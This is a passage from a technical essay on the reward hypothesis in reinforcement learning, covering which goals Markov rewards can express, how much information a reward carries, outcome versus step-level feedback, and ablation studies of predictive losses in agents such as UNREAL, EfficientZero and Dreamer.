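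In another counterexample, Alice demands a particular action in a state that Bob never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so they earn the same reward under any reward function. Bowling and colleagues don't count Alice's demand as a goal, which seems reasonable, because nothing that happens could satisfy or violate it.

To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares don't measure how many human goals are inexpressible, because people rarely want a random collection of behaviours.

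Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a finite environment and a task, either constructs a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. The designer has to describe the environment and the acceptable behaviour in full, so under the counting rule a reward made this way contains a substantial prior. They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will enter may therefore be unable to write the reward.

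### A taxi that should be both fast and safe

Suppose a taxi earns either a speed point or a safety point on each trip, and only the day's totals matter. A fast policy scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, a cautious policy scores 0 on speed and 10 on safety, and the balanced policy the designer wants scores 4 on each.

The designer might first try a weighted sum, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. The fast policy then scores 10w, the cautious one 10(1 − w), and the balanced one 4w + 4(1 − w), which is always 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the fast or the cautious policy scores at least 5 and beats the balanced one. Negative weights on both objectives could select the balanced policy, but only by penalising speed and safety.

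The Pareto front consists of the options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Vamplew and colleagues point out that weighted sums miss solutions in concave parts of this front. For example, (4,4) lies below the straight line from (10,0) to (0,10), so no weighted sum ranks it above both of those options.

A reward equal to the smaller of the two totals does select the balanced policy, because the three policies then score 0, 0 and 4. To give this reward step by step, the designer rewards each trip by the amount it raises the smaller total. If the taxi earns four speed points and then four safety points, the first four trips get no reward, because the safety total is still 0, and the next four get 1 each. A safety point on the first trip would have received no reward, so the reward must depend on earlier trips. A reward based only on the current trip would have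 to give a fixed amount a for a speed point and b for a safety point. Over the day this adds up to a × speed + b × safety, which is a weighted sum again.

The designer can solve this by keeping the running totals in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call such a record "stock" in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* and give a general recipe. If the goal is to maximise the expected value of some function of the totals, the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in that function. With discounting, the recipe needs a small adjustment and works only for certain functions, including the smaller of two totals. The reward is then Markov in the enlarged state, so whether a Markov reward can express the balanced goal depends on what the designer includes in the state.

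The taxi could also toss a coin each morning between the fast and cautious policies. Over many days it would average 5 on speed and 5 on safety, which beats the balanced policy on both, yet it would never have a balanced day. The designer therefore has to choose between comparing average totals and scoring each day separately:

| Policy | Weighted sum with equal weights | Smaller of the two average totals | Average of each day's smaller total |
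|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss each morning | 5 | 5 | 0 |

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the choice with a patient weighing a cure against its side effects, who cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients. The two methods always agree when the function is a weighted sum, and *AETDICE* (2026) explains that this is why a weighted sum reduces to an ordinary scalar reward. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third method, which applies the function to the rewards at each step and suits goals such as avoiding dangerous combinations at any moment. This method wouldn't help the taxi, because each trip earns only one kind of point, so the smaller of the two is always 0.

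The recipe with running totals scores each day separately. No scalar reward can express the goal of balanced averages, even with perfect memory. Under that goal, the fast and cautious policies are equally bad. The independence axiom then requires a coin toss between them to be just as bad, but the coin toss is best because it balances the averages.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rules that combine several rewards into one ranking of policies. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goals of maximising the lowest score, meeting as many thresholds as possible, giving one objective absolute priority, or maximising one objective subject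 to a minimum on another.

Risk causes similar difficulties. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as gains grow. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the standard functions of this kind when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state records it. Silver and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which is true at least for undiscounted tasks of limited length if the state includes the running total.

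Pitis (2023) argues in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that combining objectives with different time horizons also requires memory. Suppose one objective loses half its weight at every step and another loses a tenth. After two steps their weights are 0.25 and 0.81, so a reward that combines them consistently must depend on how much time has passed. Pitis proposes a practical scheme that needs only one extra parameter per objective.

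Skalse and Abate also examine modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to go back. In a known environment, a designer can penalise the agent for entering states from which it can't return. But no single reward expresses the goal in every environment, because a move that leaves a route back in one may remove it in another. The designer therefore needs detailed knowledge of the environment that the agent was supposed to learn for itself.

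These proofs rely on a strict definition of a task. For Skalse and Abate, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks every policy correctly, from best to worst. If the reward only has to rank one chosen policy best, a Markov reward always exists, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter definition by pointing out that agents in complex worlds seldom find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This is a good reason for an engineer to care about the results. But the title of their earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, is too strong, because the original hypothesis doesn't say that the reward must be Markov with respect to a fixed state.

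### Goals that memory cannot rescue

Memory can make up for a failure of the fifth axiom, but not of the first four. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a simple failure of continuity, in which one outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose the taxi's designer considers any chance of a fatal crash, however small, worse than any result without one. No finite penalty can express this preference. With a penalty of a million points, the taxi would still accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash to gain a single point.

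Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such preferences need a reward with two parts in strict order. The agent first maximises the probability of safety, and considers the other reward only to break ties. They acknowledge that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, and that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon. A designer who put safety strictly first might never let the taxi drive, since every trip carries some risk.

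Limits on average risk violate independence, which implies that mixing a worse option into a better one can never improve it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that an animal's many drives don't by themselves refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them and the state can record whatever changes their weights. It argues that survival limits do refute it, as when an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set level. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk. A rich feeding ground with a 2% risk is unacceptable, so the animal prefers a poor one with no risk. But a coin toss between the two has a 1% risk and provides more food on average than the poor ground, so the animal prefers the coin toss to the poor ground.

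Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. They present the axioms as requirements on rational goals and accept that people often violate them. Anyone who considers a risk budget rational will see the same example as a counterexample to the reward hypothesis.

Ávila Pires and colleagues give another example, a rule that any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable. No scalar reward captures this rule, even with running totals. But an algorithm that tracks the whole distribution of returns can optimise it in tasks of limited length.

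### The case for several rewards

Silver and colleagues treated the single reward as the general problem and multiple objectives as a special case. Vamplew and colleagues favour a vector of rewards, with one entry per objective. They argue that the scalar is the special case because it is a vector with one entry, so an agent that can handle vectors can also handle scalars.

One reply is that the agent must still choose a single action, so it needs a rule for ranking the vectors. If the rule gives each complete outcome a number and the agent maximises the average, one reward can encode the same trade-off, given enough memory. Bowling and colleagues add that vectors express more than scalars only by violating at least one axiom. This answers the objection that a single number can't represent a balanced trade-off, but not the view that strict priorities or risk budgets are rational.

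The practical arguments for vectors are stronger. If a taxi receives only a total reward, a drop in that total doesn't show whether the taxi needs more speed or more safety. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that separate rewards are easier to specify and let people identify and change the trade-off that led to a bad decision. Writing a good scalar reward is hard. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under even the most cautious of these, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers in the United States and still score as acceptable. Experiments are needed to test whether agents learn better from separate rewards.

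### What follows for a test

Anyone who tests the expressibility claim on a list of human goals should first specify what the state records, whether the reward may depend on history, whether it must rank every policy or only select the best one, and whether it must work in more than one environment. Every goal that satisfies the four original axioms is expressible if the reward may depend on the full history, but even a balanced day's work for a taxi may not be if the reward must be Markov with respect to a state that omits the past.

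These theorems provide little evidence about whether competence emerges from pursuing a reward. Abel and colleagues deliberately ignore how a reward affects learning, and they leave to future work the question of whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition. The pebble collector in the 2021 paper has a Markov reward that is easy to write, so the theorems don't affect the prediction that it would become intelligent.

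## How much information a reward carries

Even with a suitable reward, an agent may need too many attempts to learn from it. A tester can estimate the total time and compute in advance from the agent's initial success rate and the amount each attempt uses.

### Bits per attempt

Information theory measures what a learner gains from a result by how surprising the result is. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-million event carries about 20. Entropy is the average over all possible results. If an agent succeeds with probability p and receives only a pass-or-fail reward, the entropy of that reward is

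H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.64 bits and a failure carries 0.0145 bits. Since 99 attempts in 100 fail, the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt. No learning algorithm can get more than this from the reward on average.

The agent also has to wait for its first success, which takes an expected E attempts. It makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and is back where it started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. This assumes that the agent doesn't improve while it is failing.

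| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Expected attempts until first success | Bits received by then | Bits from seeing the only right answer once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 1,000,000 | 21 | 20 |

In the bottom row, a million attempts provide about as much information as one look at the answer. If each attempt takes a minute, an agent with a 1% success rate should succeed within a couple of hours, but one with a one-in-a-million success rate would need almost two years. Running a thousand simulators in parallel would cut that to 17 hours. As tasks get longer, adding simulators soon stops being enough. An agent that guesses between two options at each of 10 steps gets them all right once in 1,024 attempts, and at 40 steps it does so about once in a trillion.

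Testers should not assume that an agent's success rate is zero because it has failed every trial so far. An agent with a success rate of one in 100,000 will usually fail 10,000 times in a row, and it takes about three million failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

Text carries much more information than a reward. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman estimates that typical training text carries around 1 bit per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A 1,000-word demonstration therefore carries roughly 1,000 bits, about as much as the rewards from 1,000 attempts at the ideal success rate or 12,000 attempts at a 1% success rate.

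Schulman also shows why the limit applies to policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards. Each update takes a direction that would make the actions in an attempt more likely and multiplies it by a score for how much better than average the attempt went. The agent can compute the direction without knowing the reward, so only the score carries information about what earns reward, and further processing can't add any. If every attempt fails, the score is always zero and the agent learns nothing.

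### The argument that reward is too thin

LeCun's cake comparison, in which reinforcement learning is only the cherry, is based on how much information each kind of training signal provides. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the comparison to a 2016 conference talk. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) estimated that reward provides a few bits for some samples, human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting observations, such as the next frames of a video, provides millions of bits per sample.

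The same slides quote Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who argues that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, so it needs around 10⁵ constraints per second, and only perception can supply that many. An agent that received one bit of reward every second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, would collect only one bit for every 100,000 synapses. This is a serious problem for a learner that starts blank, but it matters less if much of the wiring is innate or redundant.

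The philosopher Toby Ord applied the argument to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, but less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens when it receives a single reward for a long chain of reasoning. For tasks that take a million tokens, it gains less than 1 bit per million tokens. He also estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to about 30 trillion bits. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the reward training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, so its rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits.

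Ord concludes that reward training produces deep but narrow skill. He points to DeepMind's Atari agents, which became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made another harder to learn. His view implies that models trained mostly with rewards will acquire fewer unplanned abilities, a prediction that later models could contradict. Zhao (2026) adds in *Why Code, Why Now* that a pass-or-fail test doesn't show where or why a program failed, whereas an existing program shows a correct choice at every token.

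These counts are upper limits on what a learner could absorb, and not all bits are equally useful. LeCun calls the bits from prediction "unreliable" in his slides, and Ord notes that much internet text has little value. Predicting exactly how every leaf in a forest will move would take an enormous number of bits, most of which wouldn't help a squirrel find food. Ord also accepts that scoring partial success could raise the information in each reward, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

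### Getting more out of a rare reward

Value learning can turn one reward at the end of a task into a signal at every step. After each move, the agent compares its old estimate for the situation with what it has just found:

δ = R + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

In the corridor from the first section, the second and third squares have values 0.9 and 1 under "always go right". If the robot steps left from the third square to the second, it receives no reward, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Because δ is negative, the step counts as a mistake. Both readings allow this kind of learning.

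The extra detail comes from combining the reward with observations of which square leads to which. However, if all the estimates start at 0, every δ remains 0 until the robot reaches the charger, so value learning helps only after the first success.

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish at chess after training on less than 70 million bits of reward, or about 9 megabytes. It trained on 44 million games, each with three possible results and therefore at most log₂3, or 1.58, bits of reward. Self-play helped because an equally strong opponent keeps wins and losses roughly balanced, so the agent avoids long runs of uninformative defeats.

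AlphaZero's success is the best reply to the bit-counting argument. The argument limits what an agent can learn from the reward itself, but the agent can work out more by combining the reward with what it already knows. AlphaZero could combine each game's result with the rules of chess, using a great deal of computation. A kitchen robot has no equivalent set of rules, so it would have to learn how its world works from observations.

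Easy tasks can also shorten the wait. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a very simple version of the network behind language models as it learns to follow links through a graph. The paper proves that a reward for the final answer teaches the network to work step by step, and that the method extends to longer problems, provided that the training data includes enough short ones. Without short problems, learning becomes infeasible. A rich world may contain easy tasks, but if a designer has to select them, the selection should count as a prior.

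### Thirteen parameters

Another reply is that a skill may need very few bits if they are the right ones. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change to a language model could improve its mathematics. They froze the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only a handful of new numbers, using fixed random matrices to apply them across the network. Some copies received a reward for each correct final answer to 7,500 school maths problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes. Other copies learned by predicting worked solutions token by token.

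The untrained model solved 76% of the test problems. With 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), reward training raised this to 91%, while training on solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, reward training reached 95% and training on solutions reached 84%.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method separates signal from noise. Four attempts at a problem provide at most four bits of reward, but over many attempts the features that lead to correct answers repeatedly coincide with reward, and the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. Training a model to imitate a solution doesn't distinguish the parts that matter from the rest, so the model's limited capacity is used on wording as well as method. The whole training run provided at most 90,000 bits of reward, and the 13 numbers could store only 208 bits.

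The result depends heavily on what the model already knew. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already have been in the weights and that training may have changed only the style, for example by encouraging longer answers. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. With 100 trained numbers, a smaller Qwen model averaged 74%, while a comparable Llama model from Meta averaged 60%.

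Their paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the same Qwen model, untrained, on the same test in a different set-up, so some of the 15-point gain may come from details such as answer format. The gains on harder material are more convincing. Across six maths tests, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training every weight raised it to 55.2%. The comparison with imitation is harder to interpret because the model had to copy solutions it hadn't written itself.

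*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, offers a similar explanation for how reward training can improve a language model in as few as ten steps. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most concern the next word, whereas every bit of reward concerns the task. Reward still provides too few bits to teach language from scratch, according to the post. On this account, reward can make small, precise changes to a strong model, which fits the gains from reward training but gives little reason to think reward could train an agent that starts with nothing.

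### Rewarding steps or only outcomes

If a single result gives so little information about a long attempt, feedback on each step should help. Theorists disagree about how much it helps, mainly because they make different assumptions about the data.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes instead of step-by-step feedback multiplies the data needed by at most a polynomial in the number of steps, such as its square or cube. The proof assumes that the data often includes the situations and actions that a good policy would produce, a condition called good coverage.

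Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. If the goal is to maximize the sum of the step rewards and the learner sees only that total, the number of attempts needed grows as H⁴ rather than H³, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about 20 times as much data, ignoring constants. Besides coverage, the result assumes that the learner can represent the true rewards and values. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, derives a smaller factor of n/ln n for chains of n reasoning steps with no redundant step, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps.

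The penalty is far larger when one mistake makes the whole attempt fail. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need about 2ᴴ recorded attempts at a task with H steps, even with good coverage of individual steps. Almost all of these attempts fail, and the failures look alike. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 attempts to get reasonably close to the best policy.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap for an agent that collects its own attempts. On a task with H steps, the agent needs at least about 2ᴴ/H attempts with outcome rewards, and about H if it is rewarded for the correct steps before its first error. For 20 steps, this is roughly 52,000 attempts against 20, again ignoring constants. These figures assume two options per step, a single correct path and an agent with no initial preference, which is close to the worst case.

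Real failures often contain useful work. Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step in 88% of a sample of 3,000 failed attempts at maths problems. An outcome reward is the same for these attempts as for complete nonsense. Step-by-step feedback can use them, but someone has to supply a judge of the steps, which is an additional source of knowledge under the counting rule.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, examines how well a final result can identify a good or bad early step. In his model, a fraction η of the signal survives each later step, so the signal shrinks exponentially. With n attempts and an initial signal strength of Δ², the final result is informative about steps up to roughly

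ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end. With η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 attempts, this is 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts would add only 14 more. Running many attempts from the same point helps little if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent attempts.

Emadi's result doesn't contradict *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, because coverage in his model gets exponentially worse as tasks get longer. His result also assumes that later steps blur the difference between good and bad early steps, which wouldn't happen if one wrong step made success impossible.

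Good coverage is plausible for a base model that already solves a task occasionally, but much less plausible for an agent that starts with random actions and has to find the good behaviour itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm for agents that gather their own data and learn only from outcomes, but it also identifies problems in which step-by-step feedback has a fundamental advantage.

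Outcome rewards can nevertheless teach a model about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes down its thoughts before judging whether a solution is correct. The thoughts must contain at least this much information about which steps are right:

uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty left by the model's errors − uncertainty about the outcome when every step label is known

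Suppose solutions are equally likely to be right or wrong, and the model misclassifies 5% of them. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the minimum is 1 − 0.29 − 0 = 0.71 bits. If knowing every step label still leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the minimum falls to 1 − 0.29 − 0.6 = 0.11 bits.

### The strict reading has more to lose

Under the strict reading, an agent can learn from its observations only as far as they help it earn or predict reward, and reward carries almost no information when success is rare. A kitchen robot that fails a thousand times before its first reward has seen a thousand examples of how sponges, water and plates behave, but it has no training target that would make it remember them.

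Under the permissive reading, the robot can learn from those failures by predicting what it will see. Schulman notes that the limit of about one bit per attempt may apply only to policy gradient methods, since an agent that builds a model of its world could learn much more from the same attempt. LeCun's millions of bits per sample are therefore available to the permissive agent too, without any human data. His argument counts more against the strict reading than the permissive one, which already includes most of what he asks for.

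Prediction can shorten the wait for a first reward, but it can't remove it. A robot that understands its kitchen perfectly still can't know that a clean floor earns reward until it has cleaned one, unless someone tells it. But it can move around and handle objects more competently, which should raise its chance of cleaning the floor by accident. If that chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected wait falls from a million attempts to a thousand.

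The calculation bears on the feasibility claim, not on the hypothesis that abilities serve reward. It also suggests looking for a difference between the readings by varying how often rewards arrive. When rewards are frequent and informative, an agent that learns only from reward may keep up with one that also predicts its observations, but it should fall further behind as rewards become rarer. Researchers can check this by comparing otherwise identical agents with and without the prediction objective.

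## Removing other training signals and measuring what is lost

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. This is the most direct way to find out how much an agent's performance depends on signals other than reward, but a careless ablation can give the wrong answer.

### How to run the comparison

A good ablation has five steps:

1. Fix the network architecture, the amount of experience and the amount of computation.
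2. Remove one training signal, or block its gradient.
3. Retune the remaining settings, such as the learning rate.
4. Train several copies of each agent from different random starting points, known as seeds.
5. Compare the final level of the learning curves as well as their speed.

Blocking the gradient from a training signal is often cleaner than deleting the signal. A gradient tells the training process how to change each weight in a network to reduce a loss. An agent that plans ahead, for example, needs a reward predictor, so deleting the predictor would also break the planner. If researchers instead block the predictor's gradient from reaching the rest of the network, the predictor keeps working but can no longer shape how the rest of the network represents what the agent sees.

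Retuning matters because designers choose an agent's settings with all its training signals in place. If they remove some signals without retuning, the agent may do badly only because its settings no longer suit it.

The fifth step separates two results that can look identical. Suppose that an agent's score after t million steps is A(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where A is its asymptote, the level at which the curve flattens out, and a larger τ means slower learning:

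| Agent | A | τ | Score after 2 million steps | Score after 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With prediction | 100 | 1 | 86 | 100 |
| Without prediction, slower | 100 | 10 | 18 | 99 |
| Without prediction, lower ceiling | 20 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

After 2 million steps, the two agents without prediction look equally bad, but one of them eventually catches up. Slower learning means that prediction reduces the experience an agent needs, which bears on whether learning from reward is feasible. Lower final performance suggests that reward alone can't teach the agent something it needs, which counts against the strict reading. Performance sometimes levels off and then rises again, so testers should decide in advance how long to wait.

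### Extra tasks in games

In an early experiment of this kind, *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), including David Silver, gave a reward-trained agent three extra tasks. The agent explored Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes and arenas, and saw only the screen image. The first task was to learn how to change the pixels in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid as much as possible. The second was to predict from three recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. The third was extra practice at estimating values from recent experience. The agent never acted on what it learned in the pixel task, and the extra tasks only helped to train the network it used to choose actions.

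With all three tasks, the agent (UNREAL) averaged 87% of an expert human's score over 13 levels, compared with 54% without them. It matched the plain agent's best score in about a tenth as many steps. Even the strict reading allows the second and third tasks, but not the pixel task.

On three of the levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried training the agent to reconstruct the image it saw, and retuned each version separately. Reconstruction made learning faster at first, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that it helps, but the final scores were lower than with no extra task. They suspect the network concentrated on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects were rarely in view.

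MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, reached superhuman scores on Atari games without being given the rules or learning to predict its observations. It learns a model of each game by predicting rewards, values and the results of its own search, so it satisfies the strict reading. But its main Atari version used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play.

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued that rewards, values and search results provide too little information to train such a model quickly. Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a consistency loss to MuZero. This loss trains the model to predict, after each action, the internal state the network computes from the next real image. That state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so it provides much more feedback than a single reward.

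Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, it had a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09. Without the consistency loss, these fell to 0.88 and 0.34, a bigger drop than from removing either of EfficientZero's other two improvements. They also trained a separate network to draw the screen from the model's predicted states. This worked only if the model had trained with the consistency loss, so the other signals had taught the model little about what would appear next.

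With more data, Ye and colleagues found that the consistency loss significantly accelerated training. They don't report that it raised the best score the agent could reach, and MuZero's scores after much longer training suggest that much of the gap is a difference in learning speed. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) removed a similar loss from a simpler agent, and performance clearly dropped in most of the five Atari games tested, but not in Kung Fu Master.

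### Dreamer and its reliance on images

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn mostly from experience they simulate themselves. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which has three networks. A world model compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts what will follow from each action. A critic estimates the return from each state, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model.

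The world model's main loss has three parts:

L = −ln p(observation) − ln p(reward) − ln p(episode continues)

Each part is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The first part trains the model to reconstruct the observation from its internal state. In Minecraft, the image alone contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. Further terms train the model to predict its next internal state.

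To find out which signal mattered, the researchers trained DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks and stopped either the reward and value predictions or reconstruction from shaping its internal state. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the 2025 *Nature* version of the paper, reports that performance depends mostly on reconstruction. The actor and critic still learned from reward in both cases, so the test concerns how the agent learned to understand its world and provides little evidence about how it learned to choose actions.

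*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) gives detailed figures for a similar test of DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games, again with a human player at 1:

| Version of DreamerV2 | Median score | Mean score | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 11.33 | – |
| Reward gradients blocked | 1.68 | 6.18 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| Image gradients blocked | 0.04 | 0.31 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

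Blocking the reward gradients barely changed the median score. The mean nearly halved, but a few games with very high scores dominate it. Blocking the image gradients left the agent hardly better than random play.

This result is weaker evidence against the strict reading than it appears, because it shows only that DreamerV2 needs image prediction. DreamerV2 was designed around reconstruction, and each ablation removed one part without changing the rest of the agent. MuZero learned many of the same games without predicting images, although its model also learns from values and search results, which give it more to learn from than the rewards that remained in DreamerV2. Showing that reward can't do the job of image prediction would require a redesigned and retuned agent.

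Differences in computation also complicate the comparison. DreamerV2 trained its actor on 468 billion imagined states but received only 50 million real observations, so a reward-only agent with the same experience could get far less training. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes that PPO, a standard method without a world model, runs about ten times as fast as Dreamer in a typical setting because it reuses less of its experience. A fair comparison should therefore include a reward-only agent with the same computation as well as one with the same experience.

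DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a curriculum. Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies for 100 million steps each, about 100 days of game time. Every copy found at least one diamond, while the three other methods they tried found none. By the end of training, though, DreamerV3 got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

The result is strong evidence that an agent can do without human demonstrations. An earlier agent that learned from recordings of human players needed 720 graphics processors for nine days, while each copy of DreamerV3 used one for nine days. But the designers supplied some knowledge by rewarding the agent for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, such as a plank, a furnace and an iron pickaxe. Under the counting rule, the first 11 rewards are priors. The designers also made blocks easier to break. The other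 methods differed from DreamerV3 in much more than prediction, so the comparison with them is not an ablation.

Later work suggests that agents don't need to reconstruct every pixel. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, which predicts internal representations instead. According to the lab, earlier agents without reconstruction consistently lagged on challenging benchmarks, and the new objective closes the gap. This doesn't support the strict reading, because Dreamer-CDP still learns by predicting its experience.

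Researchers can also remove the reward and keep a self-supervised objective. Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, gave simulated robots target states to reach, with no rewards or demonstrations. The agents learned which future states tend to follow from which actions, and chose actions that made the target more likely. Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers. Increasing the depth, in some cases to 1,024 layers, improved performance by 2 to 50 times and produced new kinds of movement. The agents were still given a goal, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone is enough to choose actions. But an ablation that began by fixing a shallow network would have badly underestimated what the agents could learn from the self-supervised signal, so testers should repeat an ablation with networks of several sizes.

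### When prediction discards what matters

A driver can't predict exactly when a traffic light will change, but needs to know its colour. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built a small environment with this problem. Each image has 12 × 12 pixels, and a patch in one corner is in one of two states, chosen at random at every step. The rest of the image changes predictably. An action earns a reward of 1 if it matches the patch and 0 otherwise, so the patch is the only part of the image that affects the reward.

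Pendharkar trained identical networks with different objectives, then tested whether a simple classifier could read the patch from each network's internal state. One objective was a small version of JEPA, the method LeCun favours, in which a network predicts its own internal representation of the next observation rather than the pixels. With this network the classifier was right 51% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right at most 52% of the time with three variants that also used the agent's actions. When the network also learned to predict reward, the classifier was right every time.

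This is because the present patch gives no information about the next one, so remembering it can't improve the network's predictions. Encoding it would only add something unpredictable to what the network has to predict. Increasing the internal state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the accuracy only from 51% to 56%. In a related world, the network learned the patch perfectly once Pendharkar made the patch fully predictable.

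Very little reward was enough to fix the problem. Rewards on 2% of the 20,000 training steps, at most 400 bits in total, raised accuracy to 77%, just above Pendharkar's 75% threshold for counting the feature as retained. Rewards on 5% of steps raised it to 100%. The reward was indispensable here because prediction alone could not show that the patch mattered, though LeCun could fairly reply that his cake analogy recommends this mix.

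Reconstruction also kept the patch, along with everything else in the image, useful or not. But an agent can reconstruct almost the whole screen correctly and still lose the object that matters most. DreamerV2 did unusually badly at Video Pinball, and its designers suspect this is because the ball is a single pixel.

Pendharkar designed the experiment to produce the failure, and ran it with three seeds in two very simple kinds of world. The networks watched random actions and never had to learn to act. The experiment therefore shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in richer worlds. An agent under the permissive reading has both signals, so it should be able to avoid the failure.

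### Changing the reward itself

An agent may also fail because its reward is badly shaped, even if reward would have been enough in another form. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They kept everything fixed except the reward and trained three copies with each of three versions:

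- Exact match: 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word, and 0 otherwise.
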